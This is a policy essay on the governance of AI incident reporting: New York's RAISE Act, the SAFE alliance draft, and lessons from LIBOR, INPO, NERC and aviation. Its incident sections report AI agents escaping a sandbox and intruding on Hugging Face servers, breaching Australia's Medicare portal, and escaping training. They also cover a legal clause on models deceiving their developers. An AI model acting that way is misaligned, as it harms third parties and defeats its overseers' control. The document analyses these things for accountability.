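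Companies accept paid board seats in open-source projects because the code is public. If a board favours one vendor, the others can copy the code and continue the project on their own. SAFE's database is confidential, so a member that suspects SAFE of burying a finding cannot take the reports elsewhere, and an outsider won't know the finding existed. SAFE therefore needs stronger protection than the foundation's usual charter provides. The simplest would be to let the paying members set the budget and have a separate panel make decisions about findings. Panellists would serve fixed terms, and a majority would not work for members.

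Large developers do give some weight to the foundation's neutrality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all back Akrites, another Linux Foundation initiative, which coordinates fixes for flaws in important open-source software. Dislike of the host is therefore unlikely to explain their absence from the alliance. Unlike Akrites, which deals with flaws in software that everyone shares, SAFE would deal with what a company's own model did.

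### Public bodies in the draft, and the case for private leadership

The fullest public criticism of SAFE's governance is *Safe for Whom?*, published in CircleID by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who used to work on technology at the United Nations Development Programme. He had once filed a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System after clipping the edge of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. He trusted the system because the report went to NASA, which neither regulates nor employs pilots. The SAFE draft has no equivalent of NASA, and Accascina found no international public institution in it.

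Accascina argued that this matters because whoever runs SAFE will end up defining what an AI incident is. He cites the internet's system of names and addresses as a precedent. In 1998 the United States government published a plan that led to ICANN, a private non-profit, coordinating that system. Accascina, who contributed to the plan, thinks private leadership was right but that it was a mistake to assume international legitimacy could come later. The American government kept its special role until 2016. He expects SAFE's categories and habits to become hard to change in the same way during its pilot phase.

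He does not want governments to run SAFE, because private organisers have technical knowledge and can act faster. The timing supports this. The alliance published its draft eight days after its own launch, while New York took more than eighteen months to go from passing the RAISE Act to imposing its first binding duties. Private bodies can also work across borders, whereas a New York office cannot order a company with no business in the state to report. He therefore proposes a modest remedy, in which bodies such as the OECD would help write the categories and data formats but would have no veto and no access to confidential reports.

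The advantage in speed has since shrunk. Four months after the draft, SAFE has not announced a board or an opening date, while New York's portal is accepting registrations. Friendly companies can write a proposal quickly, but private bodies are also slow to agree on who pays and who votes. Accascina's remedy also leaves the central problem unsolved, because the OECD could help write an excellent definition of an incident and still be unable to tell whether members applied it. To change that, public-interest members would need votes on the panel that approves findings, and some of them would need to see the evidence.

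### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an interest rate, is the best-documented case of reporters distorting a record they ran themselves. Lenders around the world used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives. The Wheatley Review, an official British inquiry, estimated in 2012 that contracts worth at least $300 trillion were tied to it.

The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, had administered LIBOR since 1986. Every working day it asked panels of large banks what interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks shortly before 11 a.m. The banks answered for ten currencies and fifteen loan periods, giving 150 rates. A bank could answer without having borrowed anything, and after the financial crisis began in 2007 there were often few actual loans on which to base an answer. A contractor, Thomson Reuters, calculated the rates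 from the banks' answers. The committee that supervised the process included people from the banks on the panels.

Until 2011, sixteen banks submitted dollar rates. The contractor dropped the four highest and the four lowest and averaged the middle eight, a method called a trimmed mean. This was sensible, but trimming only limits the effect of a false figure. Suppose the sixteen banks honestly submit 3.00 per cent, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.15.

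| What the banks do | Middle eight | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 3.04 to 3.11 | 3.075% |
| The lowest bank submits 3.20 | 3.05 to 3.12 | 3.085% |
| The lowest bank submits 9.00 | 3.05 to 3.12 | 3.085% |
| The two lowest banks submit 3.20 | 3.06 to 3.13 | 3.095% |
| The highest bank submits 3.20 | 3.04 to 3.11 | 3.075% |

In the second row, the contractor discards the false 3.20. But 3.20 takes up one of the four places at the top, so the honest 3.12 moves into the middle group and 3.04 drops out at the bottom. The rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. On a three-month contract for $100 billion, that is worth $2.5 million ($100 billion × 0.0001 × ¼). An absurdly high figure would raise the rate no more than a plausible one, so a careful liar submits a plausible figure. Two banks acting together can move the rate twice as far as one.

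Banks had two reasons to lie in their LIBOR submissions. Their traders held derivatives that gained or lost value with small changes in LIBOR, so the traders asked the colleagues who made the submissions, and sometimes friends at other banks, to submit higher or lower figures. During the crisis, banks also wanted to avoid looking weak. The association published each bank's figure the same day, and a high one could be read as a sign that other lenders thought the bank might fail. Managers at Barclays told staff to lower their submissions so that the bank would not stand out.

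A Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2008 that the bank's submissions were not honest, and the next month the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis suggesting that several banks were understating their costs. In June the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, sent the Bank of England a list of proposed reforms. The list reached the bankers' association, which held a review but left the essentials unchanged.

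Enforcement took another four years. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million. Britain's Financial Services Authority had counted at least 173 requests from traders since 2005 about the bank's dollar submissions alone. UBS paid about $1.5 billion that December, after investigators found some 2,000 requests. Fines across the industry eventually totalled around $9 billion.

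Prosecutors had less success in the criminal cases. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had served more than five years in prison, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine. The court added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict him. The difficulty in both cases was that when the true answer is a range, a reporter can choose the most convenient point in it and still have a defence.

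Early statistical evidence was mixed. *Libor Manipulation?* (Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Michael Kraten and colleagues, 2012) found odd patterns in individual submissions but judged the evidence inconsistent with a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* (Connan Snider and Thomas Youle, 2010) found that submissions clustered near the cut-off for the trimmed mean. This is where false submissions should fall, because a bank trying to lower the rate gains nothing by going far below the cut-off. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Priyank Gandhi, Benjamin Golez and colleagues, 2019) used share prices to estimate how much each bank stood to gain from a change in LIBOR, and found that submissions from 2001 to 2012 tended to favour the bank making them. The pattern was stronger at banks that regulators later punished, and it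 disappeared at all of them after the investigations began in 2010. Banks' desire to look creditworthy also influenced submissions, but less.

That timing is the most useful result for anyone designing a registry. The banks stopped manipulating LIBOR because investigators with legal powers had started reading their messages. The bankers' association still ran LIBOR in 2010, and the question and the formula had not changed.

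The Wheatley Review, led by Martin Wheatley of the Financial Services Authority, nevertheless recommended taking LIBOR away from the association. It also called for banks to base their submissions on real transactions where possible, and for most of the 150 rates to be discontinued. Individual banks' figures would be published only after three months, which gave banks less reason to submit low rates to look healthy. Parliament made submitting and administering LIBOR regulated activities, and made manipulating it a crime. A subsidiary of the exchange company ICE took over in 2014, but banks still made too few of the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop compelling banks to submit after 2021, and the last dollar panel closed in June 2023. The New York Fed publishes the American replacement, SOFR, which is based on actual overnight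 loans.

AI developers will not earn millions from a small change in an incident count, so the trading motive hardly applies to them. The reputational motive does, because a developer that reports more incidents than its rivals may look more dangerous when it has only searched harder. LIBOR's trimmed mean at least diluted one false figure among sixteen, but incident reports are not averaged, so competitors' reports cannot make up for one that a company withholds. Nor can competitors' figures make up for a large firm's false figure in a total of training compute. SAFE also resembles LIBOR in its governance, since companies that would send reports have written the definitions. So far it has no regulator who could read those companies' messages.

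### INPO

Control by reporters does not always end this way. Many people consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the most successful case of industry self-regulation in the United States, though the companies it inspects fund it and its board is made up largely of their executives. Operators of American nuclear plants founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

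INPO's main work is inspection. Roughly every two years a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO's president presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), still the standard study, executives found a bad grade in front of their peers humiliating, and the peers cared because another accident anywhere might have shut down the whole industry.

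The plants' mutual insurer adds financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reinforces this pressure because it can close a plant. That power mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives left soon afterwards. INPO had known about the problem early and could explain it in detail, but the company acted only after the shutdown had cut off the plant's income.

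The industry's results improved. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s many went a whole year without such a shutdown. INPO wasn't solely responsible. The Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the economics changed. An unreliable nuclear plant is usually unprofitable, and Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety held steady or improved after regulated utilities sold their plants to companies that lost money whenever a reactor stood idle.

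INPO's critics point to Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and both INPO's teams and the Commission's inspectors had missed it. They also object that the public cannot read INPO's findings, and worry that a regulator that can rely on good private inspectors may do less inspecting itself.

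INPO's success probably depends on conditions that frontier AI lacks. When INPO began, most utilities had local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by sharing its mistakes with other utilities. AI developers compete for the same customers. They may depend on each other's safety to some degree, since an AI disaster could bring strict rules for everyone, but one developer's embarrassing incident can also increase its rivals' sales. And no public authority can close an AI laboratory as readily as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom.

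INPO's practice of leaving lobbying to a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, would be easier to copy. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered this separation essential. It recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling and warned against placing it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. The lobby founded the Center for Offshore Safety itself in 2011. The Open Secure AI Alliance also combines safety work with policy advocacy, inviting members to help shape guidance for policymakers. An exchange that holds evidence of AI failures should not belong to an organisation that tries to influence how strictly the government regulates AI.

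### NERC

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is closer to what a government might build if it wanted the industry's expertise but did not trust the industry to use it unsupervised. Electricity companies set up its predecessor in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and for decades its reliability standards were voluntary. In 2001 NERC replaced its board of industry representatives with independent trustees. Two years later the largest blackout in North American history cut off about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the voluntary standards. The board could write to companies about such violations but could not fine them.

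Congress gave the standards legal force in 2005, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, chose NERC to write and enforce them, and they became mandatory in 2007. NERC's members still elect the trustees, who may not have ties to the companies concerned, but FERC must approve the standards and the yearly budget, which now exceeds $100 million. Electricity users ultimately pay, through a charge based on the amount of power delivered in each area. Meters already record that amount for billing, so a utility would have trouble reducing its share by misreporting.

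NERC also runs a power-generation database that is much like an incident registry. Companies have reported power-station failures to it since 1982, at first voluntarily. NERC made reporting compulsory in 2012 for conventional units of at least 50 megawatts, and in 2013 for those of at least 20. Engineers use the records to estimate how often each type of unit fails. An owner can still misdescribe the cause of a failure, but can hardly hide that a large power station has stopped, because operators in the grid's control room see the lost output within seconds. AI has no equivalent control room, so outsiders might not notice that a model had deceived its developer.

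Critics find NERC slow and too deferential to the industry. Companies help draft its standards and then vote on them. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by sector. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to produce one, but it can't write its own. In 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures so that a negative ballot could not block something FERC had ordered.

The most harmful delay concerned cold weather. In February 2011 a freeze disabled power stations in Texas and neighbouring states, and FERC and NERC staff recommended preparing plants for winter. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Ten years later another freeze knocked out so much equipment that more than four million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards in August 2021. NERC had failure reports that showed the right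 remedy, but companies with a vote on the standards were reluctant to pay for it.

This is closer to capture than anything in NERC's data, and it suggests that independence matters most in making the rules. Independent trustees and a budget that needs FERC's approval protected the collection of facts fairly well, but the rules that should have followed from those facts went to an industry ballot. New York does not have that weakness on paper, because DIGIT can make rules without a vote by developers. SAFE might well have it, since the members who would adopt its recommendations may also decide how demanding those recommendations are.

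### Federal pre-emption

A developer that cannot influence a state registry from inside may be able to get rid of it through federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling on AI reporting could close New York's registry without a vote in the state legislature. DIGIT's levy would presumably end too, because it pays for administering duties that would no longer exist.

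Supporters of a ceiling first tried to pass one in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Jones Walker pointed out that he did so days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the threat to these laws depends on judges or Congress.

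The industry is divided over this, and OpenAI has ties to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while asking for federal legislation. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a leading backer of Leading the Future, as is the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This political fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours one national framework over state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safety rules. This spending is much larger than the levy, and Leading the Future alone started with about ten times DIGIT's first budget.

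There is a reasonable case for a single federal registry. New York requires reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, while Illinois will add independent audits in January. A company in the middle of an emergency should not have to explain it to several governments in different formats. A federal office could also reach developers in every state and compare their reports with classified intelligence. Sharing reports between states would solve part of the problem more cheaply. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already have, though companies would still have to report to each state that requires it.

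New York can also choose to defer to federal rules. According to Davis Polk, DIGIT can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. This would spare developers from reporting twice, but a weak federal standard could replace New York's stronger rule if DIGIT approved it.

There would be a strong case that pre-emption met Carpenter and Moss's test for capture if Congress abolished the state duties without putting anything comparable in their place, and the record showed that developers had sought and obtained that result. Pre-emption would not meet the test if Congress replaced the state registries with a federal one that received the same reports and had the staff to read them, because this would preserve the public interest that New York's legislators identified, regardless of who had paid for the campaign.

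The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills that would displace state registries have very little time left after the November 2026 elections. Any bill not passed by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. New York's duty to report incidents under the RAISE Act takes effect two days before that deadline.

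## What must be reported, and why firms report or stay silent

### New York's definition of an incident

From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer with a model in New York will have to report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, whatever its revenue. Under the New York State Senate's S. 8828, an event counts if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
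- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation that aims to provoke such deception does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

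Suppose a model gives terrorists expert help with a nerve agent, and their attack kills or seriously injures 40 people. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and it didn't deceive its developer. So the developer would have to report the attack only if it counts as a catastrophic risk that materialised, and the threshold for that is more than 50 people. DIGIT could reasonably decide that the attack counts because it might easily have hurt more people, but the company's lawyers could argue that it doesn't.

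Only the deception clause can alert the state to a danger before anyone is hurt. The other clauses apply once somebody has been harmed, when the police and the press may well already know. But the deception clause also leaves the most to the developer's judgement, because the developer is often the only witness and has to decide whether its model was deceptive or merely wrong. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since laboratories try to provoke deception in tests and would otherwise fill the portal with test results.

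### The clocks and the form

A developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. A company therefore cannot put off the deadline by keeping its investigation open. The National Law Review advises staff to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. Infobae notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

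Both reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that doesn't read its logs may never trigger them. In a comment under Accascina's article in CircleID, reader Justin Philip Flores wrote that Anthropic had not been examining its own logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. If that is right, a 72-hour rule would not have produced an earlier report. Flores also described an escape by ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected it, but the team training the agent at first assumed that an ordinary intruder was responsible and identified their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

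New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the version in the state's legal code, lists only four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The list does not include the cause, the safeguards that failed, the organisations affected or what the developer has done since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. This is reasonable for a first notice written during an emergency, but it does not give a registry enough information to find recurring failures. DIGIT should use its power to require more information after an incident by regulation.

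Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Public reports matter most when the developer has stayed silent, so DIGIT would do well to review them too. Employees are likely to have the best information, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law. New York's general labour law does protect some employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

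### Deadlines in California, Europe and the SAFE draft

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both California and New York define an incident the same way, so the main difference between their reporting duties is California's longer 15-day deadline.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them for failing to do so. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious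 disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

SAFE's draft covers the widest range of security events. According to Axios, members would report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, believing that an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". Anthropic's July incidents, in which a configuration error had left evaluations connected to the internet, would clearly have qualified.

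| Rules | First report due | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours, plus a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not generally required |
| SAFE draft | 4 business days | Certain kinds |

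Under the draft, members would also warn affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reported a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. After the confidential report and the preliminary public one, a member would describe its repairs within 90 days. The member would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials the agent used. An investigator could learn far more from these records than from New York's four items.

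The range of reportable events matters more than the deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than SAFE's four business days, but New York does not require developers to report most unauthorised intrusions.

### How the RAISE bill narrowed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required firms to report some incidents even if no one had been injured. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a "safety incident" was either a known critical harm or one of several events, such as stolen weights or failed controls, that provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill's definition of critical harm started at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

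| | Bill passed in June 2025 | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked weights | Reportable if they showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| A model acting without a user's request | Same test | Loss of control must cause death or bodily injury |
| Critical failure of safeguards | Same test | Not listed separately |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Same test | Not listed separately |
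| Deception of the developer | Not listed separately | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Threshold for mass harm | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some of the changes broadened the law. The threshold for mass harm fell from 100 people to just over 50, and the reporting duty now applies to frontier developers of any size, where the earlier bill covered only those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. But the Attorney General can seek penalties for unreported incidents only from large frontier developers.

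Hochul's stated reason for demanding changes, a lack of specificity, is partly convincing. The June bill covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An AI agent does this whenever it takes a step that nobody asked for, and a company would have had 72 hours to decide whether that step was evidence of a greater risk of mass harm. The phrase "critical failure" of controls was also vague. But the theft of model weights is a specific event, and requiring an injury before it must be reported does not make the rule clearer. The final version also contains a vague phrase, "materially increased catastrophic risk".

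The companies' best argument for a narrow definition is that trivial reports can overwhelm a regulator. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearly scoped definitions and argued that not every anomaly, near miss or false alarm should require a formal report. Its members have an interest in reporting less, but the argument is sound for minor anomalies. It is much weaker for stolen weights, because only a few companies hold frontier weights and a theft would be rare and serious.

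According to two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, technology companies and others "aggressively asserted their views", which led the governor to temper the legislature's approach. Berman and Oberfield wrote that strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to as many as 15 days failed, but that the industry had more success with the definitions, which were softened so that only more egregious acts must be reported. They attributed the cut in penalties to Hochul's own negotiating.

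This strengthens the case for capture under Carpenter and Moss's test but doesn't prove it. Industry influence is likely, because the rules shifted away from the legislature's aim of early warning, at least for stolen weights, and there is now testimony that the industry wanted softer definitions and got them. But there is still no evidence that companies' lobbying produced the injury condition. Berman and Oberfield named no company and cited no letter or draft, and the wish to match California remains a plausible explanation. If companies did obtain the condition, they may have done so in California, before New York copied it.

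### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear about it until September, so OpenAI probably found the breach itself. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

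Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the July intrusion into its own servers. Flores dated the detection and containment to 16 July, and SiliconANGLE dated OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions using an open model on its own machines, because closed AI tools could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and had blocked the work. Nvidia published this account to promote open models, but the account also shows how much effort a victim may need to reconstruct an attack.

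California's portal was already open when both incidents happened. Its reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported either incident, or whether California officials knew about them before the public did.

New York's act was not yet in force, but its definition can still be applied to both cases. The victim's location would not matter, because the act covers a model that is deployed or operating in New York even if it does harm in Australia. The act might not cover a model still being tested in another state, which could have mattered in July. Neither incident appears to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. A duty to report would therefore have depended on the deception clause.

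The clause might apply to the Hugging Face incident. The models broke out of a sandbox, which certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, and the law treats autonomous cyberattacks as a possible source of catastrophe. But the law requires deception of the developer. The models used the stolen credentials against Hugging Face, and exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive. OpenAI could also have relied on the exception for evaluations, though that argument is weaker because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a reluctant one could have made a credible legal case that it didn't have to. The case for a duty to report the Medicare incident is weaker still, unless the agent hid its actions from OpenAI.

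Under the June 2025 bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's controls had failed critically, and its models' ability to break into another company's servers on their own is good evidence of increased risk. The Medicare breach would have been less clearly reportable, because the bill required a risk of mass harm. SAFE's draft would fairly clearly cover both incidents, since in each an AI system entered someone else's system without permission.

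SAFE's members would also have to warn the victim. New York's act doesn't require this, although other laws on data breaches may. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to DIGIT within 72 hours, the Australian government might have heard nothing until officials in New York chose to pass the report on.

### The firm's choice

Imagine a developer's engineers find in their logs that an agent entered another company's server and copied some files. The victim hasn't noticed. The developer's lawyers think the event is probably reportable but could defend a decision not to report it.

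Reporting has a cost even when the registry is confidential. DIGIT must consider passing suitable reports to the Attorney General, and the victim may eventually sue. Customers may leave if the news gets out. Suppose the company puts the total expected cost of reporting at $5 million.

Silence costs nothing unless the incident comes out anyway. If it does, the company faces the same $5 million, a $1 million penalty for failing to report, and perhaps $4 million more in lost trust because it hid the incident, for a total of $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, silence has an expected cost of $2 million and is cheaper than reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper only when the chance of exposure exceeds 50 per cent.

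| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost if a hidden incident comes out | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $10m | 50% |
| Penalty of $10m, as in the June 2025 bill | $5m | $19m | 26% |
| Legal protection that halves the cost of reporting | $2.5m | $10m | 25% |

The amounts are invented, but they illustrate how protecting firms that report can change their choice about as much as a far larger penalty for those that don't. Both measures work better when unreported incidents are likely to be exposed.

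The two OpenAI incidents fit this reasoning. Hugging Face already knew about the July intrusion and could have announced it at any time, and OpenAI went public within about five days. Australian officials did not know about the Medicare breach and learned of it only about three months later. Two cases are too few to prove that the risk of exposure caused the faster disclosure, and OpenAI may have needed longer to understand the June breach. But a registry that relies on developers' reports will be weakest in cases like Medicare, where the victim doesn't know about the breach.

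Shared learning gives firms less reason to report than SAFE's supporters hope, because a member benefits from other members' reports whether or not it submits its own. An exchange could encourage reporting by limiting access for members that never contribute, but that would penalise companies that had no incidents.

SAFE also offers no legal protection to companies that report. It relies on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he was describing companies that wanted to join, not the two developers behind the July incidents.

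Firms also share less readily once lawyers are involved. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage written reports, for fear that a court will make the company hand them over. SAFE would instead call for a careful record of what the agent did. In an earlier commentary, TinyFish noted that the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a victim's lawyer could demand that record.

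Under New York's act, a large developer that faces a claim can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield saw this as an attempt to soften liability. This modest reassurance may make a report feel less like an admission of fault, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing.

### What pilots get for reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way of warning other airlines.

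The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone, collect the reports through a new Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove identifying details before a report goes into the database, and they return the part of the form that identifies the pilot.

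The FAA added limited immunity, summarised in TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns about the violation from someone else. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, and the FAA can still record the violation.

The system received roughly 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives around 100,000 a year, or about 8,300 a month. Neutrality and immunity cannot explain all of that growth, because there are also more flights, online filing has made reporting easier, and many reports now come through airlines' own safety programmes. A better test of immunity came in 1968, when the FAA temporarily promised not to punish people who reported near mid-air collisions. It received more than 2,000 reports that year,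 far more than before, and the number fell after the promise ended. Publicity around the programme probably helped too, but the fall suggests that immunity mattered.

Immunity is especially valuable to pilots because they know somebody may have seen the mistake. An air traffic controller, for example, can see on radar that an aircraft is at the wrong height. Flores made this point against SAFE, writing that nobody has a comparable view of AI companies and that legislators would find it hard to justify offering them immunity. Accascina agreed that this was a good objection but answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

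A pilot can file a report to protect their own licence without the airline's permission, whereas in an AI company the decision to report will usually go through lawyers and managers. The closest equivalent for AI would be a confidential channel that individual engineers could use directly, run by a body that neither regulates nor employs them.

### What an AI company could be offered

A private exchange cannot promise immunity on behalf of the state, so legislators would have to provide it. New York could start with near misses. If an agent probes a boundary and fails to cross it, no victim would lose a right to compensation, so the public would give up little by granting legal protection. The state could agree not to seek penalties over a near miss that a developer reports promptly, unless the developer acted deliberately or had ignored an earlier warning. DIGIT could not make that promise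 alone, because the Attorney General decides independently whether to sue.

Incidents that hurt someone need different treatment. The aviation system excludes accidents from immunity, and by that standard neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the Medicare breach would have qualified. They should not qualify, because immunity would protect OpenAI at the expense of its victims. A narrower option is to prevent people from using the report itself as evidence in court while leaving the underlying facts available. Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the error analyses that hospitals send to approved safety organisations are similarly privileged, but an injured patient can still obtain the ordinary medical records. With this kind of protection, a company could send SAFE a frank analysis of why its safeguards failed without the other side's lawyers being able to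 use it in court, and a victim could still demand the logs.

Congress has also done this for compulsory reports. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a company's report to the federal government cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and nobody can sue the company merely for submitting it. New York's legislature could copy these protections for claims in the state's own courts, but it couldn't bind courts in Australia.

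The best arrangement is probably to require reports of serious incidents and provide a protected, voluntary channel for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treated compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices with different roles. Aviation uses both, since airlines must notify the government of accidents whether or not their pilots file voluntary reports with NASA. This combination would also address the Frontier Model Forum's concern about formal reports of trivial events without losing reports of near misses.

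### How much goes unreported

The best measurements of under-reporting come from government-run databases in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the harmful reactions reported to official schemes with fuller counts from other sources, such as close monitoring of patients. The median estimate was that 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median was only a little lower, at 85 per cent, in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

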